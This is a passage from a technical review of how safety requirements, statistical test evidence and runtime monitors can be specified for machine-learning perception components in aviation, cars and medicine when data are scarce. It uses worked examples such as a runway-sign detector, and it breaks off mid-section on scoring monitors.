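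This reveals a shortage of data but does not relieve it. Each added condition multiplies the number of situations, while the number of examples stays the same. Within each situation, Herd and colleagues still treat outcomes as interchangeable trials with a constant failure probability, so twelve images of one approach should not count as twelve observations.

### Writing the domain and tracing it to data

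All these calculations presuppose a defined operational design domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies aircraft in Europe, asks developers to describe operating conditions broadly for the whole system and in finer detail for the AI component, but does not prescribe a format. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* and try it on an experimental system that advises pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions.

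They start by describing the users, their tasks and typical scenarios, including some outside the system's intended conditions. Next they list the attributes of the environment in three groups: fixed scenery, weather and connectivity, and moving objects. They then break the system into functions and mark the ones that the AI component performs. Finally, they copy each system-level attribute that matters to those functions into the component's own table.

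Each row of the table names an attribute, marks it as included or excluded, and gives its range. The component's table also has columns for the distribution of the attribute's values and the sensor that supplies them. Any attribute missing from the table is assumed to be irrelevant, and engineers have to validate that assumption.

Turning a row of the table into a data requirement often means translating the attribute into the component's inputs. The collision system works at altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the network that gives vertical advice needs only the difference in height between two aircraft. Each may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network looks 60 seconds ahead, so the largest difference that matters is 10,000 feet. The developers therefore need examples across the whole range from 10,000 feet below to 10,000 feet above.

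The distribution column is the hardest to fill. A failure rate measured in testing applies in use only if the mix of inputs is the same, so Pai's whole calculation depends on this column. Werner and colleagues left it blank for 9 of the vertical network's 16 attributes. The other seven are constants, three of them idealised: the pilot reacts in zero seconds, and satellite positioning has no error for either of the two aircraft. They expect to complete the column once they have collected the data. This risks circularity, because a distribution copied from the dataset will always match the dataset, even if it differs from the distribution in flight.

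An invented table for the runway detector, in a simplified version of their format, shows where a low-data application runs out of entries.

| Attribute | Qualifier | Range | Distribution in use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi speed | Include | 0 to 30 knots | From recorded taxi runs | Speed sensor |
| Distance to sign | Include | Up to 85 metres | From recorded taxi runs | Camera, indirectly |
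| Fog | Include | Visibility above 300 metres | Blank (four recorded runs) | Camera, indirectly |
| Snow on the sign | Include | Up to a quarter covered | Blank (no recorded runs) | Camera, indirectly |
| Heavy snowfall | Exclude | Any | Not needed | Weather report |

Engineers can specify the range of a condition from physics, standards or expert knowledge without examples, but estimating its distribution requires observations, which the cyclone record lacks for the strongest storms. When observations are missing, a developer can assume a pessimistic frequency, use examples from a simulator or a similar setting, or exclude the condition and leave another part of the system to recognise it.

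Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the format cannot express conditions that depend on each other, such as fog only at taxi speeds below 10 knots, or limits on duration, such as glare for at most two seconds. The table gives only the full range of each attribute, so it may include combinations that nobody has tested.

### What practitioners find hard to specify

In *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight practitioners from five companies, and two academic researchers with industry experience, about the difficulties they face in this work. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The companies ranged from a start-up to a multinational telecommunications firm, and much of the work concerned cars. The interviewees included model developers, a requirements engineer and a functional safety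 manager. The team identified 17 challenges from the interviews and sorted them into six groups.

Six of the ten said that training data lacked requirements for variety or criteria for completeness. One had been told to collect data in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow, which is what the blank column in the table above would specify. Four reported that their teams had no guidelines for selecting data, and the researchers found that selection often followed undocumented habits. Three blamed an unclear design domain.

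Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics and limits for runtime monitors, and one doubted that a model's confidence score is clearly related to correct behaviour. Four could see only the inputs and outputs of their models, in one case because the supplier would not disclose the details. Engineers who do not know how a model fails struggle to specify what a monitor should look for. The interviewees also worried about computing load, because a car's computer has little spare capacity, and about monitors that reject correct detections, which lowers the performance of the whole system. One wanted the model and the monitor to provide safety together, rather than the monitor alone.

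Ten interviews can show that a difficulty exists but not how common it is, and the team chose its interviewees for variety, not as a representative sample. A later survey of six requirements experts gives some support, as all six agreed that engineers need better ways to specify variety, context and the conditions for runtime checks. They were more divided on whether requirements engineers can settle the conflict between a supplier's secrecy and a customer's need for a safety argument.

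### Other ways to specify

Engineers can write some requirements without deriving them from a failure probability. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) lists the forms in use for self-driving cars, including plain sentences, use cases, diagrams, formal logic and the dataset itself. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the research behind such methods, several of which suit applications with little data.

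One option is partial specification. Engineers can state some properties that every correct answer must have, even though nobody can define "pedestrian" completely. For instance, a pedestrian's outline must fit a jointed wire figure. Checking such properties requires no examples of rare cases, but it catches only errors that violate a stated property. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that nobody has settled how much partial specification is enough, and they expect runtime monitoring to cover part of what it misses.

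Human perception can also serve as the benchmark. If a person can still recognise an object in a darker or tilted image, the component should too. A radiology department testing a classifier on altered scans of a rare disease could increase the alterations until a radiologist can no longer find the disease, and require the classifier to find it up to that point.

Developers can also put requirements on the data. The survey describes four common criteria: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. All four need a reference for comparison, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one method that supplies one. It compares the concepts in a dataset with those in written descriptions of the field. Labels can also be unreliable. In one experiment, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. With twelve examples,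 two wrong labels would change a measured miss rate by up to 17 percentage points.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins also warn against using recall, the share of real cases that a model finds, as a measure of safety, because operation can be unsafe with high recall and safe with low recall. They found few practical methods for tracing requirements through to a trained model, and suggest that each link should come with a written reason why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. In Pai's chain, independence would be the reason connecting the per-image rate to the per-approach rate, and writing it down would allow others to challenge it.

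### What a requirement on a monitor or fallback must name

When the component cannot meet its share of the objective alone, engineers give part of the job to a monitor and a fallback, and these need requirements as exact as the component's. Let P be the probability that the component fails on one approach, m the monitor's miss rate, f the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm, and q the safety objective. Then:

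P × (m + (1 − m) × f) ≤ q

The detector whose images fail in pairs has P = 0.0013, and the limit is q = 0.0002. With a monitor that misses 10% of its failures and a fallback that fails 5% of the time, the total is about 0.00018, just inside the limit. For a detector whose twelve images always fail together, P is 0.1, so the monitor and fallback together may let through only one failure in 500.

The monitor's miss rate m has to cover the component's dangerous errors, counted per approach, because a monitor can catch most of the single images that the detector misses and still fail to catch the long runs of misses that cause harm. Engineers also have to measure m on errors that the component actually makes. If they use artificial faults, or multiply m by the detector's failure rate as though the two failed independently, they may overlook that fog can make the detector and a camera-based monitor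 fail together.

The requirements must also limit false alarms, because a monitor that sounds on every approach would satisfy any miss rate. If the monitor for the paired detector raises a false alarm on 1% of approaches and each flight passes two signs, the crew would hear a false alarm about once every fifty flights, and almost nine alarms in ten would be false. The limit also has to reflect how many alarms the fallback can handle. A pilot can look up with little effort, but a radiologist has limited time to reread flagged X-rays.

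A correct alarm that comes too late counts as a miss. *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), the master's thesis behind the Heyn interviews, lists the car industry's terms for the times involved. The fault detection time plus the fault reaction time must fit within the fault tolerant time interval, which is the time between a fault and the harm it could cause. In the example of the stopped car, that interval is about fourteen frames, and only five are left once the tracker has dropped the vehicle. The requirement should set separate time limits for the monitor and the fallback, because different teams often build them.

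The monitor's domain has to be wider than the component's, because the monitor must also recognise conditions that the component was not meant to handle. The fallback must work in the conditions that set off the alarm. For example, a pilot's eyesight is a good fallback when the camera is dirty, but a poor one in fog.

The last quantity is confidence, or how strongly the evidence must support the figures. A complete requirement for the runway monitor might read: "At the listed airports, in visibility above 300 metres, the monitor shall raise an alarm at least three seconds before braking must begin in 90% of the approaches where the detector fails to confirm a sign, and in at most 1% of all others, both shown with 95% confidence." The fallback's requirement would have the same parts: "In the same conditions, within three seconds of an alarm, the crew shall see the sign or begin to brake in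 95% of cases, shown with 95% confidence."

The monitor's miss rate would be the hardest figure to support. The paired detector would fail about 13 times in 10,000 approaches, and only those failures would give direct evidence of how often the monitor misses one.

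## How much a small body of evidence can show

Engineers who must show "with 95% confidence" that a requirement is met need a certain number of tests, which they can find with a short calculation. For rare conditions, this is usually far more tests than anyone has.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a component fails each test with an unknown probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

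(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests, all passed | Failure probability is below |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 15,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion hours | 1 in a billion per hour |

A hospital whose classifier gets all twelve scans of a rare disease right therefore cannot rule out that the classifier misses one in five patients with the disease. The strictest target in the table requires three billion flight hours, which would take one aircraft flying day and night about 340,000 years, or a thousand aircraft about 340 years.

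These figures assume that no test fails. If one does, the number of tests needed rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p, so the runway test grows from 15,000 approaches to nearly 24,000. Pai's figure of 26,393 images instead concerns how close a measured miss rate is to the true one.

The tests must also reflect the conditions of use, the component must not change, and the tester must be able to recognise a wrong answer. Even then, the 95% means that a component worse than the bound would have passed at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is not the probability that the component is good enough. To estimate that probability, an assessor also needs an opinion about the component from before the test.

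### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Two papers published in 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability that life-critical systems need. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli start from the requirement, typically a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. They then treat software as failing at random, as Pai does for neural networks.

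To measure a failure rate by testing alone, a tester has to run the system until it fails. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for ten billion hours on average before failing. That is more than a million years for one copy, or 114 years for ten thousand copies running side by side.

To try to save time, testers can use a reliability growth model, which projects how the failure rate will keep falling as programmers find and fix bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because the remaining bugs cause failures less and less often.

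Redundancy is the other hope for showing that a system rarely fails. Suppose three teams each write a version of the program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, a system that runs once per second fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the probability that the system fails in a given hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

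Testers cannot establish that versions fail independently at this level either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate more than 300-fold. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a weaker requirement or give up on measuring whether the system meets the original one.

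They make one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing would take 16 days. A radiology classifier comes close to this, since it can read thousands of X-rays in an hour, but the supply of independent, correctly labelled cases limits its testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If an observer with no useful prior knowledge sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system runs another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the probability of lasting another thousand is one half, and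 the probability of lasting another million is about one in a thousand.

Combining other kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes, provided the new project resembles the old ones. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the product, which may not match the real world. Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone.

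Littlewood and Strigini considered such strict targets meaningful because, even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years. They preferred to design the larger system so that it does not need extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidance already took a similar approach and ruled out the assumption that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

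### The argument since 1993

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged their message still valid and found that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed at most one failure in ten million demands, while a newer design was allowed at most one in a billion. They also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a universal limit of one in 10,000 or 100,000, since how much a developer can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

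The dispute extends to self-driving cars. A RAND Corporation study calculated that they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as the average American driver. A harder target would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by a test fleet of 100 cars. In an email discussion in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly because 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years.

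Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the study is about what a maker can show before anyone allows mass operation, and that a fleet of 100,000 cars is already mass operation. His answer is convincing for a first approval. Jones's arithmetic does show that evidence can accumulate quickly once a system is in wide use, though this evidence helps much more with common conditions than with rare ones.

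The runway alert needs only 15,000 approaches, which a large airline could record. Low-data applications lack enough evidence for even ordinary targets, because the conditions that matter are too rare to supply 59 cases.

### A pooled score that hid the fog

An airline could record those approaches in shadow mode, where a component receives real inputs in the real system but nothing acts on its outputs. Engineers later compare the outputs with the correct answers, which for a runway sign they could take from the airport's chart.

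Shadow mode also avoids a difficulty described in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). Once a system acts, it changes the evidence about itself. If it brakes and nothing bad happens, nobody can observe whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise.

Herd and colleagues designed CUBICS, which estimates performance separately for each situation, for shadow-mode data, but their experiment used recorded images from a public driving dataset. They trained an object detector on 70,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others, counting each labelled person as one trial. They sorted the trials by weather and time of day.

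The update treats the prior as a small number of imaginary observations. If the detector finds r of n people, its estimated recall, the share of people it finds, is:

(r + a·W) / (n + W)

Here a is the recall expected before seeing any data (the prior), and W is the weight given to it. With the usual settings, a = 0.5 and W = 2, the prior counts as one person found and one missed. The uncertainty score u is the prior's share of the total weight.

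| Situation | Found | Estimated recall | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all conditions pooled | 16,101 of 24,650 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| People, clear day | 2,758 of 4,242 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| People, rainy night | 218 of 375 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| People, fog at dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Trucks, foggy night | 0 of 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The pooled figure describes the detector's performance well on a clear day but badly in fog. The fog estimate is also rough, since with 22 observations and this prior, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.44. Even if the detector had found all 22 people, the failure-free bound would still have allowed a miss rate as high as 13%.

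Herd and colleagues varied the prior to see how much it affected the estimates. Increasing *a* from 0.1 to 0.9 left the clear-day estimate at 0.650 and raised the fog estimate from 0.217 to 0.283. Both fog figures are poor, so an engineer would reach the same decision with any of these priors.

The detector missed the only truck it met on a foggy night, yet its estimated recall for trucks in those conditions is 0.333, higher than for people in fog. This is because the estimate gives more weight to two imaginary observations than to the real one. Setting a to 0.1 would give 0.07, and setting it to 0.9 would give 0.60. Herd and colleagues defend the estimate as more sensible than the raw score of 0%, and the high u indicates that more tests are needed. But 0.333 is almost entirely an assumption, and an engineer who used it in a safety calculation without its u would be treating that assumption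 as a measurement.

Combining the situations into one overall figure gave the same recall of 0.653 as pooling, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with few tests and from not knowing exactly how common each situation is.

Labelling errors can undo the separation. When engineers are unsure of the conditions, the update lets them split an observation, so a miss that was 80% likely to be in rain adds 0.8 of a miss to rain and 0.2 to dry weather. But the update cannot correct a wrong label given with high confidence. If a weather classifier mislabelled 1% of the clear-day cases, about 42 people, as fog, the fog estimate would double to 0.5.

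The method also counts a missed pedestrian close to the car the same as one far away. It never discounts old data, so it would be slow to reveal that a detector had got worse. The 24,650 people are also not independent trials, since they appear in at most 10,000 images, and the 22 people in fog may come from only a few images.

### Starting from justified confidence

Engineers can reduce the number of tests needed by counting their prior knowledge as evidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. When there are few or no failures in the data, the unjustified details can determine the result.

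Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states one belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, a target well below the required limit p. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion. That prior puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p, where an inadequate component is hardest to tell from a good one. If θ is the prior confidence, then after n tests without a failure:

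confidence that the limit is met = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For the runway objective, with p at 2 in 10,000 and ε a hundred times smaller, the number of clean approaches needed for 95% confidence is:

| Prior confidence in ε | Clean approaches needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14,900 |
| 80% | 7,900 |
| 90% | 3,800 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs almost as much testing as the simple bound requires. Starting at 90% confidence cuts the testing to a quarter. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives the same ratio for self-driving cars, reducing RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million.

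The reduction in required evidence depends entirely on that prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could come from the record of similar systems, or from a simple safety subsystem that has no learned parts and that engineers can verify by conventional means. There is little such evidence for a neural network on its own. Strigini wrote in 2025 that confidence after safe operation still depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

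Bishop and colleagues use the method for a more modest claim, that a system will have no accident over a limited future period. If assessors are 82% confident that a system has no dangerous fault, a period of operation without an accident gives them 95% confidence in another accident-free period of the same length. With 92% prior confidence, the same evidence gives them 95% confidence in a period five times as long. A developer can thus expand in stages, though a larger fleet gets through each period of operation in less calendar time. This approach suits simple vehicles in enclosed sites. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a car for public roads has no dangerous fault.

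A single failure can take a very large amount of further evidence to offset. Salako and Muhammad considered a classifier that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. In their example, it makes about 900 billion correct classifications and then one error. An assessor who knows which type of error it was, and has grounds to believe that neither type can be extremely rare, needs about ten trillion further correct classifications to regain the lost confidence. An assessor who ignores the type needs only about a thousandth as many, so leaving out this detail makes the assessment more optimistic.

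If the assessor can set a minimum only for the total error rate, no amount of further testing is enough. A good classifier might then almost never make the type of error observed, in which case seeing it once is strong evidence that the classifier is bad. These test volumes are extreme, but the practical lesson is that a hospital's log should record whether each error was a missed disease or a false alarm.

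When Salako and Muhammad allowed for the possibility that test results depend on one another, confidence first rose with each clean test, then fell, and eventually approached zero. A very long clean run can mean that the component is good or that conditions stayed easy throughout, and under the worst-case prior, the second explanation becomes increasingly likely. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports the same reversal. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the reversal does not occur if the system may be entirely free of faults, as a very simple reactor protection system might be. Nobody could claim that possibility for a neural network that reads camera images, so thousands of taxi runs in good weather are weaker evidence than the simple bound suggests,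 even about good weather.

### Pooling conditions

Engineers can also enlarge a small sample by adding cases from other conditions, assuming that the component fails about equally often in all of them. Pooling cases this way is plainly wrong for fog in the CUBICS data, where the detector found five of 22 people. If its recall in fog were really 0.653, it would find five or fewer in only about one of 18,000 such samples, assuming each detection is independent.

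The data cannot show whether fog caused the detector to miss the truck on the foggy night. The detector's pooled recall for trucks is 0.66, so it would miss a truck about a third of the time even if fog made no difference. There is too little data to test whether pooling is valid in the cases where it would help most, so engineers have to rely on their knowledge of how the conditions work. For the cyclone model that Sun and colleagues tested, strong storms from another ocean were worth pooling, but low pressures outside the tropics were not.

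A compromise is to let each condition have its own failure rate but pull estimates based on little data towards those of related conditions. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models of this kind as a next step but have not yet built one.

### Steering tests towards failure

Rare-event sampling reduces the number of runs needed by concentrating them where failures are likely. In subset simulation, a long-established method in structural engineering, a tester draws random inputs, keeps the tenth that come closest to causing a failure, generates new inputs similar to those, and repeats. Each round reaches events about ten times rarer than the last, so five rounds of 20,000 inputs, or 100,000 runs, reach a probability of one in 100,000. Plain random testing would need about ten million runs for an estimate accurate to roughly 10%.

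It is difficult to define "close to failure" for an image. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to place images in an abstract space where failures and correct cases lie apart, then measures how near a new image is to the failures. The paper tests this on a classifier of handwritten digits with distorted inputs, where the answer could be checked by brute force. The method's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional subset simulation with tuned settings.

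The method relies on labelled examples of failure and on failures clustering together, so the search could miss a new failure unlike the known ones. It also needs a supply of realistic inputs with the right frequencies. It would save an airline computing time, but it cannot show how often fog occurs or what a snow-covered sign looks like to the camera.

### Simulation and synthetic data

Simulators and image generators can supply those inputs in any quantity. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads and more than ten billion in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini observed that when computing is this plentiful, assessors have to ask whether the simulated world is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct, since the number of tests is no longer the limit.

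Suppose a runway detector passes 15,000 simulated approaches, which bounds its failure rate in the simulator at 2 in 10,000. If one real approach in a thousand involves something the simulator cannot reproduce, and the detector might fail on all of those, the bound for real operation is 12 in 10,000. A million more simulated approaches would lower that bound only to about 10 in 10,000.

Engineers can check the simulator against real observations, but the check is weakest in rare conditions, where real data are scarce. If simulated fog gave a recall of 0.40, engineers could not tell from the 22 real observations in the CUBICS study that this was wrong, even if the true figure were 0.15. Similarly, StormGen's artificial storms are useful for finding weaknesses in a forecasting model, but engineers could use them to estimate a failure rate only after showing that they occur in the right proportions.

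### Pretrained models

Pretraining adds no test cases, and it did not prevent the CUBICS detector's weakness in fog, even though the detector started from a model trained on a large collection of general photographs. Pretraining can also spoil a test, because the model may already have been trained on the test cases, for example if a hospital's twelve scans came from a public archive.

Developers could instead use the model's record on earlier tasks as prior evidence. Suppose they have adapted it to ten other diseases and it missed at most 2.5% of cases of each. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11/12 chance that it will also miss at most 2.5% of cases of an eleventh disease. If the hospital used that prior in the conservative Bayesian calculation, it would need 22 correctly read scans instead of 59 to show a miss rate below 5%.

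The calculation assumes that the new disease is no harder than the ten before it and that the earlier results are sound. Without any prior, showing a miss rate of 2.5% takes 119 scans for each disease, all read correctly. Only relatively common diseases can supply that many scans, and these are the least likely to resemble the rare disease in question.

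## Monitors that check the component while it runs

When there is too little test data to be confident in a component, a monitor can check it at runtime, but only through indirect signs, such as an unusually dark image or a position estimate that jumps around.

### Unusual, wrong or dangerous

Engineers can build a monitor to detect unusual inputs, wrong answers or dangerous situations. These often coincide, as when fog makes a detector miss a sign, but each can occur without the others.

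| Case | Unusual input | Wrong answer | Dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds a sign at an airport missing from its training data | Yes | No | No |
| A car's camera system labels a tree as a street lamp | No | Yes | No |
| The detector misses a sign on a clear day while the pilot is looking elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| The detector finds the sign, but the aircraft is too fast to stop | No | No | Yes |
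| A weather model correctly forecasts record rainfall | Yes | No | Yes |

The street lamp example comes from *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025). They object to the common practice of treating "unlike the training data" as if it meant "unsafe", and want researchers to judge monitors by the wrong answers they catch. By that standard, most monitors that look for unusual inputs raise many false alarms and miss many errors.

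*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors in a similar way and applies the scheme to a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. An operational design domain monitor checks whether the system is operating in conditions the developers promised to handle. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs within that domain that are unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for inputs on which this particular model will fail.

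In the invented table for the runway detector, the domain monitor would need to detect heavy snowfall. The out-of-distribution monitor would need to detect a sign with a little snow on it, which is within the domain but missing from the recorded runs. Low-data applications have many such inputs. None of these monitors measures danger, which also depends on things like speed and distance, so the system still needs conventional safety checks.

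### Watching the input

A domain check compares measured conditions with stated limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) developed one for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They started from a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and traced the events that could cause it. For each event they listed the conditions that matter, such as fog, darkness and speed, and divided each condition into measurable bands. Fog has five bands, from visibility above 1,610 metres to below 60 metres. At runtime, a probabilistic model uses the car's measurements to estimate how far the object detector can be trusted in those conditions.

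They also refined the limits automatically, by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives. Two of the seven resulting rules contradict each other. In dim light, one rule puts a car travelling at 60 km/h outside the domain, and another puts the same car inside it unless the rain is very heavy. A person can spot this because the rules are short enough to read, which is an advantage of domain checks. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the weakness of domain checks is that they work well only if the component is reliable throughout its domain. Developers with little data rarely know whether this is true.

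An out-of-distribution score measures how much an input differs from the training data. One common method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it on the same images as the component, so it learns to rebuild images of that kind well. At runtime, the monitor rebuilds each image, measures how much the copy differs from the original, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a fixed limit. The autoencoder will usually do a poor job of rebuilding an image taken in fog. However, two networks can learn different features from the same data, so the autoencoder may rebuild an image well even when the component gets it wrong.

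*SafeML* describes a method that judges a batch of inputs instead of a single one. Before use, developers record how the values of each input feature are distributed within each class. In use, the monitor collects inputs, sorts them by the class the component gave them, and measures how far each distribution has moved. One of several possible measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

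D = max over x of |F_train(x) − F_field(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of values that are at most x. If D is small, the component continues. If D is large, a person or another system takes over. If the batch is still too small to tell, the monitor keeps collecting values.

*SafeML* converts such distances into estimates of accuracy and compares them with the true accuracy on small artificial datasets. On one dataset, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was about 0.93 for four classifiers whose worst measured accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00. These estimates were slightly pessimistic and therefore safe. The fifth classifier could only draw straight boundaries, which do not work on this dataset, and its worst accuracy was 0.51. Its Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was 0.77, and a different distance measure gave 0.99. This classifier was wrong on ordinary data, and a distance between datasets is a poor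 guide to such errors.

Batch size also matters. Even if nothing has changed, D will exceed about 0.38 one time in twenty for a batch of twelve independent inputs. With a thousand inputs, that threshold falls to about 0.04, but a single unusual X-ray among them shifts the curve by at most 0.001. So a hospital could use this method to notice that a new X-ray machine has changed its images, but not to notice one patient with a rare disease.

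### Watching the network's internal values

A neural network passes each input through layers of units, each of which produces a number. To build a box monitor, developers run the training data through the network and store the lowest and highest value of each unit in a chosen layer. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm when a value falls outside its stored range. A version that needs less memory stores only which units were active, and raises an alarm when a combination of active units never occurred in training.

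Another method measures distance from the training examples. Developers take the list of values z that a layer produces for each training image, and compute the average μ for each class and the covariance Σ, which describes how the values vary together. For a new image, the monitor computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The distance counts a departure as large if it lies in a direction in which the training examples hardly varied.

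Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layer to monitor or which method to use, because the best choice varies by dataset. They also cite a benchmark in which several monitors did poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

### Watching the output

The simplest output monitor raises an alarm when the component's confidence is low. It fails when the component is confidently wrong, as one of the liver-tumour models was.

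A plausibility check uses knowledge of how the world behaves. A real object does not vanish and reappear between successive video frames, so a monitor can raise an alarm when a detection flickers. The check is only useful if good answers pass it. Sun and colleagues found that even their better models produced storm forecasts in which wind and pressure did not balance, so a monitor that required this balance would reject useful forecasts along with bad ones.

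A monitor can also compare the output with a second source, such as another camera or a laser scanner. For the runway detector, engineers could use the airport chart. The monitor would take the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, look up any No Entry sign within 85 metres ahead, and raise an alarm if the detector had not confirmed it in time. This would catch missed signs in any weather, provided the chart includes them. Ferreira and colleagues note that such comparisons suit tasks that involve position and shape. No simple sensor can check which disease an X-ray shows.

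When no other sensor helps, developers can train several models for the same task and treat disagreement among them as a warning, but running them all takes more computing time. The runway detector processes twelve images before the aircraft must brake, and would have time for only two images if it shared its processor with four extra models.

### Rules about behaviour over time

Some failures show only in a sequence of outputs. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, studied an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself along the middle of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple controller steers based on these estimates.

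They used two tools. SYSAI, developed at NASA, runs the system repeatedly in a flight simulator and builds a statistical map of where it performs safely. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so the tool chooses new tests near the suspected boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, where they add the most information. R2U2 is a small runtime monitor that checks rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. One of its rules concerns drift to the right:

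¬□₁₀ₛ (cte > θ ∧ he > 0)

Here cte is the distance to the right of the centre line, he is the heading error to the right, θ is a limit, and □₁₀ₛ means "throughout a period of ten seconds". R2U2 reads the signals about once a second and raises an alarm if the aircraft is too far right and pointing further right for the full ten seconds. Allowing shorter lapses reduces false alarms. Other rules forbid the network's estimates from jumping wildly or staying frozen, and one limits operation to between 9:00 and 14:30.

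The time limit came from the SYSAI tests. The developers had trained the network only on images from 9 a.m. Its success rate was satisfactory through the morning and higher around noon, but it fell after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow lay across the runway. The rule is easy to check, but it is only a rough proxy for the shadow, which will fall differently in another season or on a runway that points another way.

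A more serious weakness of the drift rule is that both its signals come from the network. If a shadow led the network to estimate that a drifting aircraft was centred, the rule would not raise an alarm. He and Schumann add a satellite navigation unit to the system, but the drift rule does not use its position readings. The waiting time also has to suit the hazard. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 150 metres in ten seconds, so a ten-second rule would be far too slow for the runway-sign alert.

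### Scoring a monitor

Researchers often score monitors on a scale that ignores what happens afterwards. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that compare the system with its monitor, the system without it, and a system whose component is never wrong. Let S be a score for safety and M a score for how well the system does its job, both added up over the rest of the operation and averaged over all inputs:

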